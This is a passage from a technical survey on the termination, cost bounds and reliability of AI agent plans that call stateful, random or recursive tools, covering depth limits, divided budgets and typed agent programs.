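It is well typed, because its body meets the only requirement of the rule for fixₙ, which is to turn a function into another function of the same type, here from strings to strings. λ_A has the usual rules for variables, which allow any number of uses, whereas a *linear* type system can require exactly one. Nothing in the language's definition supports the "at most once" in the proof.

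Let U(n) be the number of unfoldings for this body. With a limit of zero there are none, so U(0) = 0. Otherwise, there is one for the body itself and U(n − 1) for each of the two calls to `self`:

U(n) = 1 + 2 · U(n − 1) = 2ⁿ − 1

The theorem already fails for n = 2, where the body runs three times. For n = 20, the body runs 1,048,575 times. If it also makes a one-cent model call on each run, the bill is $10,485.75, while the cost theorem's upper bound is 20 cents.

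The loop does terminate, but the bound of n unfoldings is wrong. The limit n restricts how deeply calls to `self` can nest, like the petrol in McBride's engine, and both calls start with their own allowance of n − 1. If all calls drew on one shared counter, the bound would hold.

The ordinary agent loops that the compiler builds from configuration files run their rounds in sequence and call `self` at most once per round, so they end within n rounds, as the theorem says. An agent that splits a task in two and gives each half to a copy of itself, which is a fairly natural thing to do, doesn't fit this pattern.

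A corrected bound needs two more numbers. For an agent that turns strings into strings, let b be the most times that one execution of the body can call `self`. Let k be the most model and tool calls that it can make apart from those inside the calls to `self`, and let c be the highest price of any call. For n of at least 1, the cost is then at most

k · c · (1 + b + b² + ... + bⁿ⁻¹)

If b = 1, this is k · c · n, which gives the 40 cents for the ordinary agent when k = 2. Setting b = 2 and k = 1 gives the $10,485.75. Calls in loops inside the body count towards k. If the body contains an inner loop of ten rounds with two calls each, k is at least 20, and an outer limit of 20 allows at least 400 calls.

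The bound also needs a value for c, which requires a limit on sizes. In Liu's agent loop, each round adds the tool's result to the text the model reads in the next round. Suppose the text starts at 1,000 tokens and each result is capped at 500. Over 20 rounds, the model then reads up to 20 × 1,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + ... + 19) = 115,000 tokens, nearly six times the 20,000 it would read if the text stayed at its starting length. Because the results accumulate, the total grows with the square of the number of rounds even though each result is capped. To make the growth linear, the runner has to cap the accumulated text as well.

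## What changes when a tool has memory or answers at random?

A *stateful tool* may answer the same question differently on different occasions, because its answer also depends on a state that earlier calls or outside events can change. We can describe such a tool as a machine that turns a state and a command into a new state and an answer:

(state, command) → (new state, answer)

A counter, for example, has a number as its state. On the command "next", it adds one to the number and returns the result. An ordinary function is a tool with only one state.

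If a program can compute a tool's answer and next state from its current state and the call's arguments, and only the plan changes that state, then memory doesn't let plans compute anything an ordinary program couldn't. This is because the single machine that imitates a plan and its computable tools can also keep each tool's state on its tape. When outside events change the state, as with a thermometer or a shared database, those events are extra input that the machine can't work out from the plan and its arguments.

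Outside changes can also make a plan's result wrong even when every answer it receives is true. Suppose one account holds $100, a second holds $0, and a plan adds up the balances. It reads the second account and gets $0. Somebody then transfers the $100 from the first account to the second. The plan reads the first account, gets $0, and returns a total of $0, although the accounts held $100 between them throughout. The plan would always be correct if the balance tool were a fixed function. A tool that returns both balances in one call would avoid the problem.

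Extra questions can also be harmful when a tool has memory. If a plan asks a fixed yes/no oracle three successive questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, it can instead ask all seven questions it might need. But if the tool is stateful, the four unnecessary calls may change the answers to the other three.

### A loop that relies on repeated answers

The following program uses an open-ended loop, so it is not a plan in the restricted language:

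```
a := call T("x")
b := call T("x")
while a and b differ {
  a := call T("x")
  b := call T("x")
}
return a
```

If T is any total function, both calls return the same answer and the program ends after two calls. If T is a counter, a and b differ by one in every round, so the program never ends. So a proof that a program ends with every oracle may fail for stateful tools if it assumes that the same call always returns the same answer.

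Loop-free and bounded-loop plans still end when their tools have memory, because their termination proof only requires each call to return.

The program that runs a plan could also make answers repeatable by storing the first answer to each question and reusing it. The loop above would then end after two calls with any total tool. But a plan that calls `status` twice to see whether a parcel has moved would always conclude that it hasn't.

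Resource bounds need more care than termination. The bounds on text sizes used g(n), the length of a tool's longest answer to any question of at most n characters. A tool that adds every command to a log and returns the whole log may have no such function, because its answer to the same command gets longer with each call. A cap on answer length therefore has to hold in every state the tool can reach.

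### Finite memory and an endless tape

How much a tool's memory adds depends on the caller and on whether the memory is finite. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies callers that have a fixed amount of memory but can make any number of calls. The motivating case is a family of neural networks that process text one token at a time and store everything they remember in B bits. Such a network has at most 2^B internal states, so it is a *finite-state controller*, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it receives symbols.

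They prove that a tool with finite memory adds almost nothing to such a controller. A larger controller can replace the tool by tracking a pair (s, m), where s is the original controller's state and m is the state the tool would be in. When the original would issue a command, the larger controller looks up the tool's answer and new state in a fixed table, then updates both s and m. If the tool has |M| states, the larger controller needs about log₂|M| extra bits of memory, or about ten bits for a tool with 1,024 states.

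The theorem also requires a finite *interface*, meaning that commands and answers come from fixed, finite lists. Finite memory alone isn't enough, as the universal interpreter `run` shows. It stores nothing between calls, so it has only one state, which takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But its commands are strings of any length, and no finite table can list its answers to all of them. Zubić and colleagues also require the tool to read the original input one symbol at a time, updating its finite memory after each symbol. If the tool could set its memory by an arbitrary rule, a single bit could record whether the input is a program that halts.

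A loop-free plan can handle such a tool in much the same way, by keeping the tool's state in a variable and branching on it. This works only if the starting state is known and nobody else is using the tool.

A tool with unlimited memory can let a finite-state controller imitate any Turing machine, even if the tool's commands are very simple. Zubić and colleagues consider an endless tape with a finite interface, consisting of commands to read the current square, write a symbol on it, and move one square left or right. The controller stores the Turing machine's internal state, reads the current symbol, looks up what the machine would do, and issues the corresponding write and move commands. It repeats this cycle until the machine halts, making at most three calls for each step of the machine.

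To check whether two n-bit strings match, reading one after the other, a controller without a tool must be in a different state after each possible first string. If two first strings led to the same state, the controller would give the same answer for both, although only one can match the second string. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, or 1,048,576 for strings of 20 bits. With the tape, one fixed controller can compare strings of any length by marking off matching bits, because the memory it needs is on the tape.

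These theorems cover only deterministic tools, and they don't classify everything between a finite memory and a tape. Zubić and colleagues leave open how much power counters, stacks and write-only stores add in this setting.

A caller with fixed memory needs repeated calls. *To Infinity and Beyond*, the earlier study of tool use in this family of networks, proves that a network limited to one tool call must fail on tasks whose range of likely outputs keeps growing, such as adding longer and longer numbers. After the tool answers, everything the network writes depends on which of its finitely many states it is in. A loop-free plan does not have this limit because its variables can hold strings of any length, so it can add numbers of any size with one call to `run`.

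The experiments in *To Infinity and Beyond* fit the theorem. In training, a Mamba network learned to add numbers of up to five digits by moving pointers through a memory and reading one symbol at a time. It then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Networks with no tool, or with only one tool call, showed little or no ability to handle longer numbers.

### Running a short plan again on saved state

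If a loop-free plan makes at most k calls, one run can change a tool's state at most k times. When the tool is the tape, the run can visit only about k squares. This limit disappears if someone runs the plan repeatedly and the tool keeps its state between runs.

The plan below carries out one step of a Turing machine. `load` and `save` keep the machine's internal state between runs, and `read`, `write` and `move` operate the tape.

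```
q := call load()
s := call read()
if q = "A" then {
  if s = "1" then {
    d := call write("0")
    d := call move("right")
    d := call save("B")
    return "running"
  }
  else { ... }
}
else { ... }       (one branch for each pair of state and symbol)
```

If the machine has reached its halting state, the plan returns "halted" instead. Every run ends after at most five calls, and a checker can confirm this from the plan's text. But running the plan repeatedly until it returns "halted" simulates the Turing machine, so no checker can decide in general whether the plan will ever return "halted". A timer, a job queue, or a person who keeps pressing a button may supply the loop that the plan lacks.

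Blockchains are a worked-out example. In Bitcoin and similar systems, each transaction spends the outputs of earlier transactions and creates new ones. An output can carry data and a *script*, a small program that decides whether a later transaction may spend it. Designers often leave loops out of script languages so that checking a transaction takes a predictable amount of time.

Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov (2018), in *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine*, show that a system with such scripts can still be Turing-complete. They use Rule 110, which repeatedly transforms a row of zeros and ones. A new bit is 1 if the old bit or its right neighbour was 1, except when the old bit and both its neighbours were all 1. Earlier work had proved that this rule can carry out any computation. In the simplest version, an output stores a whole row, and its script accepts a transaction only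 if the new output contains the next row and the same script, so each transaction computes one row.

A row can grow without limit, however, and a very long row would take too long to check. Chepurnoy and colleagues therefore store a single bit in each output. A typical transaction spends three neighbouring bits and creates three copies of the new bit, which later transactions can use for the next row. Each check then has a fixed maximum size, and the computation can continue across transactions for as long as users submit them.

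Tang, Chow and colleagues (2026) use the same design in *Staged Multi-step UTXO Workflows via Recursive Invariants*. They attach a rule to each transaction, and the system checks that rule again when the next transaction arrives. One of their rules requires the number in each new transaction to be the sum of the numbers in the two before it, and requires the new transaction to carry the same rule. Starting from two ones, this produces the Fibonacci sequence. They prove that such one-step rules are Turing-complete if the chain of transactions is unbounded and the numbers can be arbitrarily large, but their prototype uses 256-bit numbers.

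A limit on one run therefore doesn't limit a series of runs. If each run costs at most five cents, a thousand runs may cost $50, and only a budget that persists between runs can prevent this.

### Looking things up in a long history

Many AI agents also work in small steps on saved records, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) analyses agents that break a task into subtasks, see only a few records at a time, and can't revise earlier ones. After finishing a subtask, an agent returns to the task that created it. Viriyasuthee proves that a basic version of this agent is equivalent to a *deterministic pushdown automaton*, a finite-state controller with a stack from which it can read only the top item. Such an automaton can check whether brackets match, but not whether two long strings are equal.

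Retrieval, which lets the agent look up its old records, helps only if the lookup mechanism has its own memory. An agent with a finite view can write only finitely many different queries, so if each query always pointed to the same place, the agent couldn't reach most of a long history. In Viriyasuthee's stronger model, the system gives every record a reference and computes each new reference from the current one. The same request for the next record can then return record 6 one time and record 7 the next, much as "move right" leads to different squares of a tape. With these stateful queries, the agent is Turing-complete.

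Retrieval also saves repeated work. Suppose a task has 30 parts, and each part needs the results of all the earlier parts. An agent that can't look up finished results has to recompute them each time it needs them, which takes at least 2²⁹ operations, or more than 500 million. With stateful retrieval, the agent has only 435 dependencies to look up.

### Landin's knot

Storage can even create an endless loop within a single run, if a program can store functions and call them later. The typed lambda calculus, the minimal language of functions that Liu extended for agents, guarantees in its simplest form that every program ends. Adding memory cells that can hold functions breaks the guarantee. Koronkevich and Bowman (2023), in *One Weird Trick to Untie Landin's Knot*, give a short example, which in ordinary notation looks like this:

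```
id(x) = x
r     = a new cell that contains id
f(x)  = (the function now in r)(x)
put f into r
f(0)
```

Before the fourth line runs, f(0) would fetch `id` from the cell and return 0. Afterward, f(0) fetches f from the cell and calls f(0) again, so it never returns. The program contains no loop, and the definition of f never mentions f. The trick is called *Landin's knot* after Peter Landin, who described it in 1964.

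People usually blame the knot on storing functions, but Koronkevich and Bowman think this is too broad. A function can use variables from outside its own text, which make up its *environment*. The environment of f contains the cell r, so putting f into r makes f part of its own environment. They propose to prevent this by giving functions and cells levels:

- A function has the highest level of anything in its environment, or level 0 if there is nothing there.
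- A cell has a level one higher than the functions it may hold.

In the example, `id` has level 0, so r has level 1. Since f uses r, f also has level 1, so r can't hold it. Programs could still store many other functions. Koronkevich and Bowman conjectured that every program would end under such a rule, but had not proved it. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) describes another type system that allows stored functions but prevents the knot by controlling which parts of a program own each cell.

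The small plan language avoids the problem because its values are strings, and a plan can't call a string as a function. A tool that stores text therefore doesn't cause the problem unless another tool can run the text.

### Tools that answer at random

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a plan that calls one twice with the same question may get two different answers. Wang's *stochastic-oracle Turing machine* models this situation with a Turing machine that can make random choices and an oracle that draws each response from a probability distribution. The distribution may depend on the question, the original input, and the exchange so far.

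Wang's results depend heavily on the distinction between cached responses (stored and reused) and fresh ones (drawn anew each time). Both kinds occur in other work. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, use a *random oracle*, which picks a random answer to each new question and repeats it whenever the question recurs. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), all answers are independent, even to repeated questions.

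With cached responses, the loop that waits for two answers to agree ends after two calls. If T returns a fresh coin toss each time, the two answers disagree with probability 1/2 in every round. The chance that they disagree n times in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the program ends with probability one, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough. Wang considers only computations that end with probability one.

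### What asking again can correct

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be lost or not, and a plan asks a language model which it is. The model says "lost" 80 percent of the time if the parcel is lost, and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Let d be the difference between these two probabilities, here 0.5. (For questions with more than two possible answers, d is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions.) Wang proves that with a cached response to the only informative question, the highest possible chance of being right is

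(1 + d) / 2

which is 75 percent in this case. Asking the same question a hundred times doesn't help, because the plan gets the same response a hundred times. Asking a different question may help if its answer carries additional information.

Getting a fresh response from each call can raise this limit on accuracy. If the plan calls the tool 15 times and concludes that the parcel is lost when at least nine responses are "lost", it is right about 98 percent of the time. With the best decision rule, the chance of error falls exponentially as the number of calls grows.

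To choose nine as the threshold, we had to know how often the model says "lost" in each case. A plan without this information can take a majority vote, but voting is reliable only if the right answer is also the most common one. The table assumes that there are two possible answers and that each call is independent:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
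|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

In the last row, more calls make the plan more likely to return the wrong answer. The benefit of voting also depends on the calls making independent errors. If a badly worded question causes the same error every time, eleven votes contain little more information than one.

A plan can do much better if it can check answers, for example by running tests on a piece of code. Then it needs only one correct answer, even if most are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of m answers is correct is

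1 − (1 − p)^m

If each call succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, a plan with bounded loops needs 21 calls for a 99 percent chance of success, and no fixed number of calls removes the chance of failure. A program with an open-ended loop could repeat the call until it succeeds, which takes five calls on average but has no maximum.

This calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, and Wang leaves imperfect checkers as an open problem. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones. With p = 0.2, an answer is correct and accepted 20 percent of the time, and wrong but accepted 0.8 × 5 percent = 4 percent of the time, so one in six accepted answers is wrong. Allowing more calls makes the plan more likely to find an answer that passes, but it doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

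### Errors over many calls

Even very reliable calls can add up to an unreliable plan. If each of k calls is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 1 percent:

| Calls | Chance that all answers are right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If the errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one error in k calls is still at most kε, where ε is the chance of an error in each call. When ε is 1 percent, this bound is a useful 10 percent for ten calls, but it reaches 100 percent at a hundred calls and is then useless.

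A wrong answer doesn't always lead to a wrong result. In the order plan, any word from `status` except "lost" gives "wait", so confusing "delayed" with "in transit" doesn't change the result. The numbers in the table are therefore lower limits on how often a plan is right, assuming the plan is right whenever all its answers are.

Repeating each call can limit the errors. If a plan asks every yes/no question three times and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong vote falls from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. A plan with 100 questions then makes 300 calls and gets every answer right about 97 percent of the time. Longer plans need more repetitions per question, but not many more, because each repetition reduces the chance of a wrong vote by a roughly constant factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses this in a proof about computations with random oracles, where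 the number of samples at each of T steps grows with the logarithm of 100T. If the required accuracy stays the same, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the samples per step by only 1.6.

### Random tools that remember and act

Agentic oracles, which can themselves use tools and change files, are often random and stateful. In Wang's definition, the question, the oracle's hidden state and the state of its surroundings determine a probability distribution over responses and new hidden states.

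The hidden memory can save money. Suppose an oracle receives 100 observations of 500 tokens each, one at a time, and must choose an action after each. With memory, it processes 50,000 tokens. Without memory, if every choice depends on the whole history, the caller must resend the history each time, which takes 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens. The saving is smaller if using remembered text also costs money. If each remembered token costs a tenth of the normal price, the oracle with memory costs as much as processing 297,500 new tokens.

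The risk is that the oracle does something irreversible. Repeating a question can correct a wrong answer, but it can't bring back a deleted file. Wang analyses tasks with L stages, where each call has one of three outcomes. It completes the current stage with probability p, makes the goal unreachable with probability π, or changes nothing, so that the caller can try again. Since failed attempts without consequences don't matter in the end, the chance of getting through one stage is p/(p + π), and the chance of finishing is

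(p / (p + π))^L

Suppose a task has 20 stages and each call has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task. If half the calls complete a stage, the task succeeds 67 percent of the time. If only a tenth do, it succeeds 15 percent of the time. The risk per call is the same, but a less capable tool needs more calls, so the total risk is higher.

Some tasks also have dangerous steps that no strategy can avoid. If there are m of them and each ruins the task with probability at least r, the chance of success is at most (1 − r)^m, however many tokens the caller uses. With 50 such steps and a 2 percent risk at each, that limit is about 36 percent.

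The same arithmetic applies to a plan that someone runs every day on saved state. If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 runs is 37 percent, and that chance approaches zero as the runs continue. Wang proves that the chance of avoiding such damage forever is positive only if no step is certain to cause it and the risks of all the steps add up to a finite number. If the risk is constant, however small, the sum is infinite.

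### Bounds that hold for every answer

A random tool's answers determine which path a run takes through the plan's request-response tree, but they can't add a path to the tree. A property that holds on every path therefore holds in every run. For example, the order plan makes at most two calls even if `find_order` is a language model that returns made-up order numbers. This guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each answer is, whether errors cluster, or whether an attacker chooses the answers.

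Some safety properties hold on every run, whatever the tools do. For example, if a plan calls `delete_file` only in a branch where `approve` has returned "yes", then every run gets approval before deleting a file. This doesn't guarantee that the approval was justified, which depends on whether the answer was right. Correctness generally holds only on some paths, so we can usually prove only that it holds with some probability.

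Guarantees about individual runs don't always give a guarantee about the average. Suppose `toss` throws a coin until it lands heads and returns the number of throws, so it returns n with probability 1/2ⁿ. A bounded-loop plan can use the answer like this:

```
n := call toss()
x := "1"
repeat n times { x := call add(x, x) }
repeat x times { y := call ping() }
return "done"
```

The first loop doubles x in every round, so the plan calls `ping` 2ⁿ times. It ends for every answer that `toss` can return, and half of all runs make only four calls in total. But the average number of calls to `ping` is

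(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is infinite. If the runner refuses any loop count above 1,000, the plan can reach at most n = 9. Larger values of n then lead to a refusal, and the average number of calls to `ping` is only 9.

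## What changes when a tool can call tools or run new plans?

A plan language forbids recursion, but a *recursive tool* can bring it back. Such a tool can call other tools, itself, or the program that runs plans, so one plan can start others. Here is about the smallest example, a plan named `answer`:

```
y := call helper(x)
return y
```

`helper` reads the name of a plan from a settings file, runs that plan on x, and returns the result. If the settings file names `answer`, then `answer` calls `helper`, `helper` runs `answer`, and this repeats forever, even though the code of neither one contains a loop or refers to itself.

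A *call graph* has a point for each plan and tool, with an arrow from each one to everything it can call. Here the arrows run from `answer` to `helper` and back, which makes a cycle. A checker needs both texts and the settings file to find this cycle.

By the termination theorem for plans, a plan ends if every call returns. But `helper` returns only if the plan it starts ends, so applying the theorem here would assume what we want to prove.

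The settings file isn't essential either. Suppose a tool `run_plan` takes the text of a plan, followed by that plan's inputs, and runs it. Consider this plan:

```
y := call run_plan(x, x)
return y
```

If we run it on its own text, it starts another run of itself on the same text, and so never ends. The trick comes from the lambda calculus, where functions have no names, so a function can refer to itself only by receiving itself as an argument. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) works through the factorial function in this style.

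The same trick can do useful work. The next plan has two inputs, p and n, and we start it with its own text as p and 0 as n:

```
t := call test(n)
if t = "yes" then { return n }
else {
  m := call add(n, "1")
  y := call run_plan(p, p, m)
  return y
}
```

It returns the smallest n for which `test` answers "yes". Each plan in the series makes at most three calls, but the series as a whole can search without limit, which restricted plans cannot do. `run_plan` acts like McBride's unlimited driver, so with a tool that adds one, plans can again compute every computable function, and no checker can decide in general whether they end. A checker could reject every cycle in the call graph, but it would then reject this search even when some n is certain to pass the test.

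### Cycles in real agent programs

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four AI agents, two of which fell into a recursive loop of clarifications. The loop went unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,549 agent projects to find out how common such faults are. Its program, IAL-Scan, builds a graph much like a call graph, with extra arrows for connections that agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) make implicitly. It then looks for cycles that can keep reaching a costly step, such as a model call, and checks whether a firm limit covers them. It reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In 17 of the 68, an agent or tool could re-enter itself. Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, accounted for 45 of the 68. Both let developers set up repetition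 through library calls, so the source code may show no loop.

That is fewer than 1 percent of the projects, but the true number is probably higher. When IAL-Scan can't determine from the code what a call will reach, it doesn't draw a definite arrow, so it might well miss the cycle through `helper`.

Other designs use recursion on purpose. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The language model receives only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to examine the rest. That code can start the same procedure on any piece of the prompt, even inside a loop. On a task of comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58 when its code could call a second model, and 76 with three levels of calls. A related design in *Recursive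 Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) keeps a stack of texts, and the model reads only the top one. When the model has solved a subproblem, only the answer passes down to the text below.

So there is a good reason to allow recursion, and the question is how to keep it under control.

### Ranking the tools

One repair is to give every tool a whole-number rank and let it call only tools of lower rank. Every call then ends, provided that each tool makes finitely many calls and its own code finishes whenever those calls return.

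The proof is by induction on rank. A tool of rank 0 calls nothing and its own code ends, so it returns. A tool of rank r makes finitely many calls, all to tools of lower rank, and these calls return by the induction hypothesis. The tool's own code also ends, so the tool returns. The plan ends because all its calls return.

Ranks alone do not guarantee that a tool returns. A tool that calls `status` every minute until a parcel arrives has a valid rank, but the tool never returns if the parcel is lost.

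Under this rule, `helper` can't have a rank if it may start a plan that calls `helper`, because its rank would have to be lower than itself. A plan runner is still possible if it comes in several versions. The rank-1 version accepts only plans whose tools have rank 0, the rank-2 version accepts plans whose tools have rank 0 or 1, and so on. No version can run a plan that calls that version, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply. Koronkevich and Bowman's levels for stored functions work in much the same way. The runner has to check each plan's tools just before starting it, because the plan's text may not exist earlier.

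Ranking guarantees an end but not a maximum number of calls, since a tool may read from an earlier answer how many to make.

Ranking the tools also forbids harmless recursion, such as summarising a document by splitting it in half and treating each half the same way. We can allow this by ranking the calls instead, so that a tool may call itself if the inner call has a lower rank than the outer one. Roy and colleagues use this idea in λ-RLM, a restricted version of recursive language models in which a fixed program replaces the controlling code that the language model would otherwise write. The program divides a text into k parts, divides those again until each has at most τ tokens, passes the small parts to the model, and combines the results. The rank of a text with n tokens is the number of divisions it still needs, log_k(n/τ) rounded up. Each division lowers the rank by one.

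For example, a text of a million tokens has rank 7 if k = 2 and τ = 10,000. It is split into at most 2⁷ = 128 parts, and the model handles these parts plus one question about the type of task. The proof assumes that the model always returns on texts that fit into its window, and that the fixed routines always end.

The program may make fewer or more than the 129 calls that Roy and colleagues state as an exact total. It makes fewer if it skips parts that look irrelevant. For summaries, it also calls the model to merge partial results, and the total leaves those calls out. Merging at every level could add another 127 calls.

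The restriction doesn't seem to reduce quality much. In 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, λ-RLM beat the unrestricted design 29 times, and it was up to 4.1 times as fast.

### Limiting the depth

Another repair limits how deeply calls can nest. The first call has depth 0, and every other call is one level deeper than the call that made it. The runner refuses any call deeper than d and returns a failure message instead. If each call makes at most b further calls, there are at most bⁱ calls at depth i, so the total is at most

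1 + b + b² + ... + b^d

For b = 5 and d = 4, this is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781. The total grows quickly with d, to 3,906 for d = 5 and 488,281 for d = 8.

All these calls end if the code at each level ends. A call at the maximum depth d starts no further calls, so it returns when its own code ends. A call at depth d − 1 waits only for calls at depth d, which return, so it also returns when its own code ends. The same argument applies at each level up to the first call. The depth limit does not stop an endless loop in the code at any level.

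The depth limit also achieves little without a value for b. Zhang and colleagues use a limit of 1 by default and tested limits from 0 to 3. With a limit of 1, the outer model's code can call a model, but that model can't start further calls. The code can make any number of calls in a loop, and the outer procedure repeats until the model sets a final answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that if each round adds a fixed amount of text, the model's context window will eventually fill. This caps the number of rounds, but not the number of calls in each round.

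Their reported costs are correspondingly uneven. On one task at depth 2, a run with GPT-5 cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have cost far more than the rest. They leave the problem of exploding costs from such calls to future work.

A limit must also cover the whole cycle. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a maximum number of turns inside a larger loop, in which an evaluator checks its answers. Each time the evaluator rejects an answer, it restarts the agent with a new allowance of turns, so the larger loop can continue forever. A depth counter has the same weakness if some route to a new plan resets it. For instance, a tool might start a plan by sending a request to the agent's own web address, and the server would treat this as a new task at depth 0.

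### Dividing a budget

The third repair gives the first plan a budget of B units. Each step of computation uses one unit, and a run stops when it has no units left. A run that calls a tool or starts a plan must give it part of its budget, and may get back whatever is left. The whole tree of calls then takes at most B steps, however deep it is.

This holds because the number of steps taken so far plus the number of units left across all runs is always B. The sum starts at B. Each step uses one unit and adds one to the number of steps, so the sum stays the same. Handing over units or giving them back only moves them between runs, which doesn't change the sum either. The number of steps can therefore never exceed B.

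Unlike the other two proofs, this one doesn't assume that anyone's code ends, because an endless loop uses up its budget. With 1,000 units, the cycle between `answer` and `helper` stops within 1,000 steps. But the runner has to count every step against the budget. If it counts only calls, a loop that makes no calls can run forever. Waiting for a dead server takes no steps, so waits need a time limit as well.

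Limiting each agent separately doesn't cap the total the way dividing a budget among them does. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a user's request passes along a chain of agents, each with ceilings on cost and on further delegation, and these ceilings can only decrease along the chain. Under that rule alone, an agent with a ceiling of 100 steps could give each of five helpers a ceiling of 99, and the helpers could take 495 steps between them.

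*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) does require agents to divide their budgets. For each of six resources, including tokens, seconds and tool calls, an agent's own use plus the budgets it gives to other agents must not exceed its budget. The paper proves by induction over the tree of agents that total use stays within the first agent's budget. A checker can test the rule before the first model call, in time proportional to the size of the graph. The theorem assumes that every tool call uses a fixed amount of resources and that every agent's run is finite.

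An agent that divides its call budget among other agents also needs to keep some calls for itself, which is easy to forget. In the worked example, an agent with 100 calls gives 50, 35 and 15 to three others, leaving none for its own use.

Parallel agents can also overspend a shared budget if they check it at the same moment. For example, if five agents each see the same $10 and spend $4, they spend $20 in total. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending, and found this pattern in 11 entries of its wider catalogue. When Khan reproduced the pattern in an experiment, the agents exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs. Khan prevents this with the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. A shared counter with a proper lock also had no overruns in 30 runs, but a programmer can forget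 the lock.

Whether a budget holds also depends on when calls are charged to it. Language-model providers report how many tokens a call used only after it has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Khan's system instead reserves an estimate of the highest possible cost before each call, and refuses the call if the budget doesn't cover it. With the default estimates, it reserves four to six times the actual cost. It also fails when the provider charges for hidden reasoning that the caller's output limit doesn't cover.

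The last difficulty is that refunds can lead to overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for agent A and one for agent B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The controller concludes that A has failed and refunds A's share, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget of two.

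The solution keeps the unit charged until there is reliable proof that the payment did not happen. If no proof ever arrives, the unit is lost, which wastes money but can't cause overspending. An agent that works for two others must not add their budgets together if both budgets refer to the same units. The guarantees hold only if every payment goes through a gateway that enforces these rules.

### Typed programs that call further agents

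The three repairs limit how much recursive tools can do, but not which actions they take. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) addresses this problem with ELBA, a system in which a language model writes Haskell programs that can call further agents.

Every Haskell expression has a type, which records what kind of value it produces and which side effects it may have, such as writing to a file. A call to the function `agent` sends the model a prompt, a list of functions it may use, and the type that the result must have. The model replies with a program. If the program has the wrong type, the model receives the error message and tries again. Otherwise ELBA runs the program, which can itself call `agent`, for example to look at a search result before deciding what to do next. A parent agent can impose stricter rules on such a call, but it can't relax the rules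 that apply to itself.

One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. Only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP produces values of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. In a test, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

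Zhou and colleagues prove that such guarantees still hold when programs call agents. Let L be a typed language, and let L-agent be L with agent calls added, where each call has a result type and a depth limit. Traces in both languages include only tool calls with observable side effects. A *type system property* for a type t is a property of sets of traces that holds for every program of type t. Their theorem is that every type system property of L is also a type system property of L-agent.

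The proof replaces agents with ordinary code. For each depth limit n, we define a function aₙ in L that does the same as an agent call with that limit:

- a₀ always returns "no result".
- aₙ₊₁ gets a program from the model and checks its type. If the type is wrong, it returns "no result". Otherwise it takes every agent call in the program, which can have a limit of at most n, substitutes the corresponding function from a₀, ..., aₙ, and runs the outcome.

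This isn't circular, since each function uses only functions with smaller limits. The same substitution turns any program of L-agent into a program of L with the same type, so the new program has the property. By induction on the depth limit, it also produces the same traces as the original, so the original has the property too.

In this proof, Zhou and colleagues treat the model as an oracle that computes some function, so the same request always gets the same program. They assume nothing about the program's quality, and it may even come from an attacker. Real models can give different replies to the same request, but caching the replies would fix this where it matters.

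The theorem covers any property of side effects that the types enforce, such as "every entry written comes from DBLP" or "the program opens files only in this folder". It would also cover a limit on the number of tool calls with side effects if the type system enforced one. It doesn't cover termination, since Haskell accepts programs that run forever. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer type systems could add termination and resource bounds.

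A stricter type checker would not be enough for this extension. A program that makes two calls and stops has the same trace as one that makes two calls and then loops silently, so a property of traces can't tell them apart. The proof also assumes that L contains a function that runs the text of L's own programs, but the diagonal argument rules out such a function if every program in L ends. We could avoid this second problem by treating the function as an outside tool and arguing by induction on depth, as for the depth limit.

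### Writing the program in advance

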